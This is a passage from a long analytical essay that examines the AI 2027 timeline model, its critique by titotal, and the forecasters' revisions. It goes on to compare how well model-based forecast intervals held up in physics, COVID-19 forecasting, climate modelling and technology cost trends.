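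Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. The second gave December 2028, with an interval running past 2050. Forecasters from FutureSearch put their own inputs into the second method and got 2032, about five years later than the 2027 Jurkovic got from the same equations.

### A deadline built into the curve

In the superexponential runs, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

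time = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only T₀/α in total. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 10%, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or around January 2029.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, made this property the centre of its case in June 2025. Rearranging the sum gives the horizon at time *t*:

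H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

After 45 months, the bracket is negative and the formula returns complex numbers. Neither the starting horizon, H₀, nor the threshold for a superhuman coder affects when this happens. The next table shows the consequence for Lifland's median threshold of ten working years (20,000 hours), without any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
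|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 | 55 months | 33 months |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, making the starting time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the forecast arrival date by eight months. A Reddit user had already noticed a similar effect after entering a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the published code. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

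A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds is implausible, but the superexponential curve also greatly reduces the effect of the required horizon, one of the widest inputs in the model. Lifland's range for it runs from a month to 1,200 years, a factor of more than 14,000. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the date by 62 months on the exponential curve and by 13 months on the superexponential curve.

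Uncertainty about the doubling time does affect the forecast, because T₀ determines when the horizon becomes infinite. But Lifland gave only a 10% chance to a doubling time above nine months, and a nine-month doubling time puts that date at October 2032. In nine out of ten superexponential runs, then, the horizon is infinite by October 2032 whatever the threshold, and the assumed speed-ups make the date even earlier.

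### Fixed numbers and missing curves

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They gave no range for this figure, though titotal considered it one of the most influential numbers in the model. They also gave no range for the starting horizon, despite the wide error bars on METR's plot, and fixed the required reliability at 80% and the share of progress due to algorithms at one half.

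Of these, α was the most serious omission in principle. Without speed-ups, an α of 5% lengthens the wait from 37 months to 51, and an α of 15% shortens it to 28. An error in the starting horizon matters much less, since halving it adds at most 4.5 months on either curve in the table.

A range for α would still have covered only one family of curves. The model had no S-curve that levels off, and no curve that accelerates without becoming infinite. Even the subexponential runs reach any threshold eventually. To show how much this left out, titotal drew six curves with some claim to fit METR's data and read off when each would reach Lifland's threshold:

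| Curve | Date |
|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-ups | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2035 |
| S-curve levelling off at 10 hours | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them and chose the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily. The first date has passed, and the second would now require a horizon of about a working week to reach ten years within a month. The other four dates still run from 2029 to never.

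titotal also found the reasons for superexponential growth weak. One was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. The model's curve needs it to take only about 60% as much progress. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Another reason was that METR's trend had recently become steeper, but a one-time gain from a new training method would look the same.

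As a third argument, Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that companies were releasing their AIs sooner after training, and that allowing for this would tilt the trend further towards acceleration. But as titotal pointed out, a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it really was, so allowing for it would have the opposite effect.

The "exponential" runs were exponential only when time was measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The assumed research speed-ups made them superexponential in calendar time. A reader who saw 45% weight on exponential growth could easily miss this assumption and think that those runs continued METR's straight line.

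The second method also had problems. The write-up fits an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never uses the fit. It uses a range for the saturation date entered by each forecaster. The fit also depends on an assumed ceiling well above the best human performance. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve levelled off near the current score, though that ceiling is no more reliable than the assumed one.

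### The bug and the graph

titotal ran the model's research speed-up backwards in time as a check. According to the formula, progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

Most of this discrepancy came from a coding error. Lifland had meant the extra speed, m − 1, to grow exponentially, but the code made *m* itself grow exponentially. Halfway to the superhuman coder, *m* should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The next table separates the effect of the error from the effects of the two modelling choices. It uses Lifland's medians and counts only the months needed to reach a 10-year horizon.

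| Growth in the time horizon | No research speed-up | Speed-up as intended | Speed-up as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 months | 48 months | 38 months |
| Superexponential | 37 months | 24 months | 19 months |

The superexponential curve halves the predicted wait. The intended speed-up shortens it by about another third, and the bug shortens it by a further five to ten months. In Lifland's simulations, the bug reduced the median by a similar amount, nine months.

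Other complaints were about presentation. The team had shared a graph of time horizons rising towards 2027, and two of its members, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed to new AIs falling near its curve as evidence for their forecast, but the model had not produced that curve. The graph's caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%, and the graph left out the two earliest AIs in METR's data. The forecasters later found that the curve didn't match the caption either. titotal also thought the charts, code and appendices made guesswork look like rigorous research.

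These are fair criticisms of how the team communicated, but addressing them would not change any forecast date. Addressing the structural objections or fixing the bug would change the dates, but only the bug had an agreed correction.

### What Lifland conceded and what he disputed

Lifland first replied in a comment under *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, also speaking for Kokotajlo. He agreed that the choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary" and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about which function to use, but he still found titotal's gently accelerating alternative less plausible than his own. He also defended adjusting estimates by judgement and including important factors for which no data exist, arguing that leaving them out would only make the guesswork less visible.

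By then he had revised the model, and the new version put the chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%. He said that removing superexponential growth would make that chance significantly lower, but still above 10%. The remaining probability depends partly on the research speed-up, which the model includes whichever growth curve it uses.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a much longer answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It says that the forecasters corrected everything titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised and made a few small improvements of their own. Together, these changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They also dropped the argument about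 release delays and accepted that the RE-Bench step had little point.

They still defended superexponential growth and now thought the 45% probability they had given it was too low, partly because Kwa and colleagues had argued that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks depend mainly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. Those skills help at every step, so improving them should lengthen the horizon quickly.

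They responded to the nanosecond example by arguing that nobody should change only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a much less capable AI should start with much slower doublings. On their curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a first doubling time of about 16 years and would take about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the example, but the 2029 deadline remains for an AI that starts at 15 minutes. That deadline follows from two numbers, one of which had no range.

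In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put about 90% on superexponential growth but called the difficulty of setting its shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other was disagreement about what time horizon full coding automation requires. He gives past data only some weight because his belief in eventual acceleration doesn't depend much on whether it has already begun.

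He set the curve's shape by estimating how hard various jumps in the horizon would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. According to the December reply, they implied that the function accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He looked for a better function, found none that was equally simple, and kept the old one with a median reduction of 8% per doubling. The simulations still use this function in every run, although he believes its shape is wrong.

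In their reply, the forecasters agree "to some extent" with titotal's charge that the model severely underestimates uncertainty, and add that they have further uncertainty outside the model.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's strongest complaint was about use. People were making life decisions on the basis of what titotal considered a shoddy toy model, when they should have been looking for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

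The forecasters replied that nobody can avoid making assumptions about AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to start law school is betting on when AI will transform legal work, even if she refuses to name a probability. Calling the timeline extremely uncertain doesn't help her decide, because spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years would lead to very different plans from taking AI companies' own short timelines seriously. The forecasters compared AI 2027 to military war games about Taiwan, which are useful preparation even though no game predicts the war.

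An explicit model also lets other people change the parts they distrust. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praised titotal's critique, the writer mentions setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in the published code because the curve looked suspicious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, treated the exchange as the way models get less wrong, with someone publishing an answer at length and others finding the mistakes.

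Some of titotal's readers were not persuaded. One, JWS, argued that a formal model can be worse than no model, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's. Precise numbers can make people more confident than the reasoning behind them justifies.

The nine-month bug supports the defence, since nobody could have found such an error in an intuition. But a physicist needed weeks of spare time and correspondence with the team to find it, and by then almost a million people had visited the website. Publishing the code helped improve the model but did little for readers who had seen only the headline date.

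### The replacement of December 2025

AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025. It combines forecasts of coding automation and of what happens afterwards, using the same formulas throughout. The forecasters divide the results into three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model extends METR's trend to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then projects when the leading company will have it. Shortages of chips, money and recruits can slow growth in compute and staff, which delays the date. AI assistance with research brings it forward.

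In the second stage, AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing which directions to pursue, picking experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher at this and can do all AI research without people. How long that takes depends on how good AIs already are at research taste when coding is automated, how quickly they improve, and how much a shortage of computation for experiments slows them down.

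The third stage ends at superintelligence. Better taste makes research more productive, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before, even with no extra computation. With Lifland's median inputs, improvements in taste alone are too slow for this, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

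The new model treats the shape of the time horizon trend in much the same way. Each doubling needs *d* times as much progress in effective compute (counted in orders of magnitude) as the one before it. In those units, the horizon grows exponentially when *d* is 1, superexponentially when *d* is below 1, and subexponentially when *d* is above 1. The old model had three options for the shape, each with a fixed rate. In the new one, Lifland puts about 10% on values of 1 or more and spreads the rest widely below 1. This is another example of Draper's continuous model expansion, since it turns a structural choice into an input. The new model still includes no trend in which the horizon itself reaches a ceiling.

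### Why the date moved three to five years

With Lifland's median inputs, the old time horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential. The new model gave December 2031. The forecasters broke down the five-year gap from the earlier of those dates:

| Change | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI speeding up research | 2 years | Equations, including the bug |
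| Computation for experiments added as a requirement for research | 1 year | Equations |
| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | 1 year | Inputs |
| Other estimates, mostly about the time horizon trend | 1 year | Inputs |

About three of the five years therefore came from changed equations, and the bug accounts for perhaps nine months of that. New measurements account for only 0.6 years, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old median inputs predicted. The AI Futures Project says the modelling improvements changed its views more than the new evidence did.

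The largest item came from the old model's assumption that if AI doubled the productivity of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. This did not allow for improvements becoming harder to find, and the forecasters had not realised they were assuming it. The assumption had little to do with the curve that critics had argued about most.

Lifland's May 2025 revision had already shown how much structure mattered. Accounting for diminishing returns moved the median of the time horizon method by 13 months, letting superexponential growth begin later moved it by five, and giving α a range, which titotal had called for, moved it by one. Putting ranges on the existing parameters would not have accounted for diminishing returns, because the original equations left them out.

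The shape of the trend still matters. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model forecast an Automated Coder in 2029. Replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one moved the forecast to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024. The same structural change therefore delayed the forecast by five years or one, depending on the doubling time. This is partly because a superexponential curve and a recent increase in speed are two ways of describing the same bend in the data.

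### Earlier again in 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates, and it was. By August 2026 the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, defined as the speedup AI gives software engineers minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI had doubled engineers' speed, that the uplift was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The uplift therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028, compared with the December forecast of 2029. The forecasters described their latest change in dates as slight, so most of the shift seems to have happened in the first months of 2026.

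This time both the evidence and the method had changed. Anthropic's staff surveys put the speedup from AI at 1.25 times and, seven months later in April 2026, at four times. Kokotajlo used lower figures, partly because he thought employees probably overestimate the speedup. The new method was a structural change because it used uplift and revenue, as well as the time horizon, to set the requirement.

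The forecasters also compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. In August 2026, they estimated that progress on the measures they could check was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

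That is a good result for such a specific story, and the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation," was close to what happened. Other parts were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects or made computation a national priority in the way the scenario described. The largest quantitative miss was public attention to AI, though the forecasters wondered whether they had measured it with a poor survey question. AI's contribution to research was also further behind schedule than most measures, which they attributed partly to having overestimated its starting point.

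Measuring progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace does not test the scenario's shape, because the calculation assumes the path in AI 2027 and measures how far the world has moved along it. Most of the scenario's dramatic acceleration comes in 2027, so a forecaster who expected steady exponential growth could have done about as well on the part that anyone can check so far.

### Were the intervals wide enough?

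Readers who examined the equations and code of the April 2025 model prompted corrections that moved Lifland's median by 27 months, with almost no new evidence about AI. That shift was larger than the 22-month gap between the median and the 10th percentile in the original distribution.

The May 2025 revision also roughly doubled the width of the 80% interval for the time horizon method, from about 13 years (October 2025 to 2039) to about 26 years (April 2026 to 2052). By December, the chance of a superhuman coder arriving before the old model's median date was only 9% under the new model, compared with 50% under the old one. In the forecasters' later judgement, therefore, the first distribution did not extend late enough and had far too much probability in its first two years.

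On the other hand, its 80% interval easily contained every later median. As with Cotra's interval, this doesn't establish good coverage, because the later medians are still forecasts, largely from the same people.

The arrival of a superhuman coder will provide only one observation for testing the original model. The model gave a 90% probability that none would arrive by October 2025, and none did. Any arrival before 2039 will fall inside the model's interval, which would be consistent with a sound model, a bad one whose errors cancelled out, or a vague one.

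The time horizon provides an earlier check, but it doesn't yet show which of the two main curves is more accurate. After 20 months, in November 2026, Lifland's median inputs give an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours on the exponential curve and 12 hours on the superexponential, before counting any research speed-up. METR's latest figure is about a working week at 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was in early 2025, it is now around 8 hours, between the two predictions.

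By January 2028 the same curves would reach 40 hours and about 1,500 hours, and even very noisy measurements could tell them apart. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have given up measuring horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs much more.

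## How often do model-based intervals fail in other fields?

Nobody can score the AI timeline distributions yet, because the milestones they forecast have not arrived. In other fields, scientists have published intervals from models and measurements and later learned the true values. Most sets of these intervals contained the true values less often than stated, sometimes far less often. Most of the exceptions came from people who combined several models or set the width of their intervals from earlier misses.

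### Error bars on physical constants

Old error bars on physical constants should be easy to check, because a constant such as the speed of light never changes and later experiments have measured it much more precisely. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared older estimates of several constants with newer ones and found that the new values often fell outside the old error bars. They counted a new value as a surprise if it lay more than 2.3 of the old estimate's standard deviations away, which should happen in only about 2% of comparisons if errors follow a bell curve and the stated standard deviation is right.

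Laboratories working at the same time also disagreed. Youden reports in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of either laboratory's stated error. If the error estimates were correct and equal in size, the results should differ by more than three times the stated error only about 3% of the time.

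The stated errors often came from repeated observations under controlled conditions. Repetition averages out random errors, but a badly calibrated instrument shifts every reading in the same direction. This shift corresponds to the bias term in Kennedy and O'Hagan's work. Similarly, a forecaster who runs one set of equations ten thousand times does not remove errors in the equations themselves.

Very large errors are also more common than a bell curve implies. Shlyakhter and Kammen found in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development* that an exponential curve describes their frequency well. They explain this with a distribution whose mean and standard deviation are uncertain. An error of at least five standard deviations should happen about once in 1.7 million measurements under a bell curve, but about once in 1,200 under a two-sided exponential with the same standard deviation.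 Someone who corrects for overconfidence by widening a bell curve may therefore still give too little probability to extreme outcomes.

### Single models and combinations of models

The largest test of forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, to which universities, companies, government agencies and individuals submitted weekly predictions of reported deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) compared the predictions with what happened over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. It evaluated 28 models, which together had made 556,050 predictions. Two of the models were deliberately naive, and one combined all the eligible submissions.

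None of the 28 models' 95% intervals achieved 95% coverage. The median coverage was 79%, so deaths fell outside a typical model's intervals about four times as often as they should have. The table gives forecast results for the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead. The error score penalises both misses and unnecessarily wide intervals, and the naive baseline scores 1 by definition.

| Forecast | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Error score |
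|---|---|---|---|
| MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Combined forecast | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Naive baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| Median of all 28 | 79% | 41% | 0.89 |
| SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The combined forecast had the best score and came close to the stated coverage at both levels. It was seldom the best forecast for a given state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. We would expect this if individual teams had left out the disagreement between models, though we can't tell from coverage figures alone why an interval failed.

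The baseline did surprisingly well given that it contained no epidemiology. Its central forecast was last week's number of deaths, and the width of its intervals came from the size of earlier week-to-week changes. Only three of the other 27 models had better coverage at 95%. Its forecasts were not especially accurate, as the error score shows, but its intervals were wide enough to reflect that. DeepGLEAM's 50% intervals were much too wide while its 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, so widening or narrowing the whole distribution would have improved one and worsened the other.

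Many failures probably came from assumptions about behaviour and policy. The organisers had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in the pandemic, but most teams made forecasts that depended on particular assumptions about the coming weeks. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change. Lifland and Jurkovic's AI forecast was conditional in a similar way.

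Coverage was worst when trends changed. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, even the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage reached 95%, but only because the intervals were very wide. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* also reports that the combined forecast's intervals for deaths did well in May and June 2020, but that most models' intervals were often unreliable between August and December.

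A few teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. For the two that did so in every state, the error score was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week. Their intervals widened for later weeks, but not enough to allow for large increases in deaths.

Each COVID-19 team chose both its model's structure and its parameters, so the results don't separate the two sources of uncertainty. Climate researchers can separate them more cleanly, by running one climate model many times with different parameter values or by collecting runs from models built by different research centres. *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) compared four single-model collections with two multi-model ones. The single-model collections had 17 to 128 runs and varied 13 to 31 parameters at once.

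To test them, the researchers ranked each observation of the present climate among the corresponding model results. With nine runs, for example, an observation can fall in any of ten places, from below all the runs to above them all. If the observations behave like further draws from the same distribution as the runs, they should land in each place equally often. If too many land at the two ends, the runs are too similar to one another.

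The multi-model collections passed the test on a global scale and, if anything, were slightly too spread out. The single-model collections were generally reliable for average temperature, the temperature trend and rainfall, but some had too little spread for other quantities, such as air pressure at sea level. The same contrast appeared with the next generation of 28 climate models.

The single-model collections also disagreed about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Yokohata and colleagues cite a range of about 2–5°C from varying the parameters of a British model, 4–10°C from a Japanese one and 2–3°C from an American one. The Japanese and American ranges do not overlap, so at least one must miss the true value, and the Japanese model's runs alone could not have shown this.

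This evidence favours varying the structure, but it has limits. Yokohata and colleagues could not tell whether the narrowness was inherent in using a single model or came from how the modellers chose the parameter values. For the American model, the modellers had kept 100 of 2,276 runs to reflect what observations allowed. The test also used the present climate, which modellers already know and can tune their models to match.

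### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Analysts can reach very different results from the same data and question. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The 161 researchers knew they would all be co-authors whatever they found, so they had little reason to look for a striking result.

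The teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates, and no two of their statistical models were exactly alike. The 95% confidence interval was entirely below zero for about a quarter of the estimates and entirely above zero for 17%. The rest were compatible with no effect. The teams drew 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23, and judging in 12 that the data could not test it.

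Although the true effect is unknown, at least 17% of the intervals must miss it, when only 5% should. The 17% that lie wholly above zero are wrong if the effect is zero or negative, and the quarter that lie wholly below zero are wrong if it is positive.

That calculation assumes that every team was estimating the same effect. Engzell (2023) disputes this in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. Teams could choose which measure of immigration to use and which of six policy areas to study, from pensions to housing. Immigration might affect support for some of these and not others, so intervals on opposite sides of zero could both be right. Engzell also points out that most estimates were close to zero and that much of the variation was within teams. The published study the exercise was based on had a similarly broad range of results.

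Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis. Engzell's objection weakens the 17% figure, but it makes the comparison with AI timelines closer, because timeline modellers also have to decide what to measure, and time horizons, coding uplift and revenue may give different dates.

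The source of the variation is also hard to find. Breznau and colleagues identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as the choice of variables and the type of statistical model. Together with the researchers' characteristics and the experimental conditions, these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. Expertise and prior beliefs explained almost none of it. Breznau and colleagues suspect that many small choices, most of which analysts hardly notice making, add up and interact. If so, a modeller who lists a few major alternatives to her own equations may still miss much of the spread that independent modellers would produce.

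### Widths taken from past misses

The best evidence in favour of trend forecasts comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They used historical costs for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. Their model is a generalised version of Moore's law, with costs falling exponentially at a different rate for each technology:

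log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The average yearly change is μ, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. A shock has a lasting effect because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. Forecasts further into the future are therefore less certain, even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

She doesn't know it exactly, of course. If she estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of her error is

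K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and the second from the error in μ, which moves the forecast further off course every year. With five past changes and a 20-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80, so the error in μ accounts for 80% of the variance.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from each point in the past, using the five most recent cost changes, and comparing them with what happened next. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast error by its predicted size to put all the technologies on one scale, so they could pool the errors and compare them with a single theoretical distribution.

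The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value. If the distribution otherwise had the right shape, an 80% interval would have contained the true cost only about 66% of the time, and a 95% interval about 88%.

The simple model assumed that each year's shock was independent of the last. In the data, an unusually large change tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for the strength of this effect. Estimating θ from the cost histories gave about 0.25, but the resulting distribution was still too narrow, and statistical tests rejected it. They then chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the forecast errors. With that value, the distribution fitted well across all 20 forecast distances, and the tests no longer rejected it.

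So Farmer and Lafond got good coverage only after using the forecast errors to correct the width of the intervals, and they judged the result on the same errors. This reuse matters less because they adjusted only one number to fit more than 6,000 errors, and nothing guaranteed that one number would work at every forecast horizon. The result is a success for a model with no information about why any technology improves. The errors also include the effects of several sudden breaks in the trends, which they did not model separately. A forecaster could set the width of an AI forecast in a similar way if she had enough past errors.

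The choice of technologies probably made the results look better than they should have. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting in an early year could not have known which technologies would later fail this test. Progress also tended to be slower than predicted in longer-range forecasts, though this tendency was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

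Intervals that hold up in such a test can be very wide. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of changes in solar module prices to estimate that the price typically falls 10% a year. They put the chance of a higher price in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Their formula gives a median of 15 cents per watt for 2030, with an 80% interval from 4 to 56 cents. At the typical rate, the price would take about 26 years to fall from the top of that interval to the bottom.

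Moore's law predicts a technology's cost from time, while Wright's law predicts it from how much has been produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the two against each other and found that, in the vast majority of cases, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Averaging their forecasts would therefore do little to reveal how far off both might be. The medians of the compute-based AI models could likewise be too close together because the models share errors.

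### Intervals that hold only inside a model

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) gives a general account of these failures. "Model-land" is the imaginary world in which a model's equations are true. Probabilities there are well defined, and more computation always gives a better answer. A forecaster who presents the share of simulation runs with some outcome as the real probability of that outcome implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

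The real world may also produce events that the model cannot. Thompson and Smith call such an event a Big Surprise, and give the banking crisis of 2007–08 as an example. Many central banks and academics used economic models that had no financial sector, so a banking collapse may have been impossible in those models under any parameter settings. Unlike an outcome that the model merely rated as unlikely, a Big Surprise invalidates the model's probabilities, because they depended on an assumption that has turned out to be false.

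Thompson and Smith see two ways out. One is to test the model repeatedly on outcomes that nobody knew when the forecast was made. This works for tasks like predicting tomorrow's weather, where forecasters soon build up thousands of results. The other is for experts to judge how far the model is likely to be from reality. This is the only option for what they call climate-like tasks, where the outcome comes too late or only once.

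In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 assessment, climate models gave a central 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. If the models' distribution and the experts' distribution are both bell curves with the same centre, the experts' standard deviation is 1.7 times as large and their variance 2.9 times. Uncertainty outside the models would then contribute nearly twice as much variance as uncertainty inside them. Cotra, by contrast, thought the uncertainty inside her own model was larger than the uncertainty outside it.

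This is a judgement and not a measured failure rate, since nobody can yet measure the temperature in 2100. But it concerns the same type of multi-model collection that Yokohata and colleagues found slightly too spread out for the present climate. A collection of models can represent known conditions well and still give too narrow a range for conditions nobody has observed.

Thompson and Smith warn that in chaotic systems, such as the atmosphere, even a tiny error in the equations can eventually make a forecast wildly wrong. This part of their argument applies less well to AI timelines, because timeline models are mostly smooth curves and are not chaotic. A small change to a feedback loop can still move the forecast date by years, but a modeller can usually see why.

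They also doubt that averaging imperfect models gives a meaningful probability. It is fairly clear how to spread probability over the possible values of a parameter, because they are numbers, but there is no obvious way to spread it over all the functions that might be the true model. The COVID-19 results suggest that combining models can work well in practice, but the Forecast Hub could check its combined forecasts every week, and a combination of AI timeline models would have no such record.

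### How much of this carries over to AI?

Forecasting AI timelines is a climate-like task, because each model makes one forecast of a milestone years ahead, and modelers have often replaced the model long before the outcome is known. Even a clear outcome would be only weak evidence about coverage. Distinguishing intervals that contain the outcome 80% of the time from intervals that contain it 66% of the time would require the results of at least 30 independent forecasts.

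The other fields also have fewer independent cases than their totals suggest. The half a million COVID-19 predictions all concern one disease in one country, and a change in behaviour could make most of the models wrong in many states at once. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts come from 53 technologies and overlap heavily. They allowed for this in their tests by simulating whole datasets with the same structure.

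None of the failure rates can be used as a correction factor for AI, because the intervals began with very different widths. Multiplying both METR's two-year interval and Cotra's many-decade interval by 1.7 would make little sense. The causes of failure are more relevant to AI than the rates, because AI modellers can also rely on one set of equations, assume that policy will stay the same, or estimate a slope from a few recent points.

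AI may also be outside the range of past experience. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. METR's time horizon has recently been doubling every 3.6 months. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger random shocks. This is a reason to expect less predictable progress in AI, though it requires extrapolating the pattern far beyond the data.

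Forecasters can test their predictions of some inputs to timeline models, such as chip prices, spending and time horizons, every few months. Such checks revealed Cotra's error about algorithmic progress. But good forecasts of the inputs would not establish that the milestone follows from them. A milestone also may never arrive, whereas costs and death counts have a value on every date.

People may dispute when an AI milestone was reached. Researchers sometimes revise death counts, but they agree on what they are counting. No company is likely to face the choice between human engineers and AI that defines an Automated Coder. Other definitions leave a range of several years, such as the time between the first new automation and full automation in GATE. Two people who watched the same events could therefore disagree by several years about the date, and so about whether an 80% interval contained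 it.

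## Does leaving out structure always make a distribution too narrow?

The record in other fields suggests that a forecast from a single set of equations will usually be too narrow, but not always. Adding a second structure can narrow a distribution, or it can move the centre by years while barely changing the width.

### When a second structure narrows the forecast

The between-model term in Draper's variance formula can't be negative, so a mixture's variance is always at least the weighted average of its members' variances. The mixture can still be narrower than its widest member.

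The small model has a six-month doubling time and ten doublings to go. Suppose the forecaster decides growth might be superexponential and gives half the weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. She keeps the same ranges for the first doubling time and the number of doublings.

| Forecast | Median wait | 80% interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
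| Constant doubling time | 5.0 years | 3.1 to 7.9 years | 2.0 years |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 3.3 years | 2.1 to 5.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Equal mixture | 4.0 years | 2.4 to 6.9 years | 1.9 years |

Adding the structural uncertainty she used to ignore has shrunk her 80% interval from 4.8 years to 4.5. The accelerating version has a narrow distribution because the number of doublings matters less, as in the AI 2027 model. If she had started with that version and added the constant doubling time, her standard deviation would have risen from 1.2 years to 1.9. So the effect of leaving out a structure depends on which structure the forecaster already has.

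More generally, suppose she adds model B, with weight *w*, to model A, and their means are Δ years apart. The mixture has a smaller variance than model A alone when

(1 − w) × Δ² < σ_A² − σ_B²

If A has a standard deviation of 10 years, B has one of 3 years and they get equal weight, adding B narrows the forecast unless the means are more than 13.5 years apart. If B is at least as wide as A, adding it cannot reduce the variance. For METR's trend, the straight line was the narrowest of Moss's three rising curves, so adding either of the others had to widen the forecast. An alternative can more easily narrow a forecast as wide as Cotra's.

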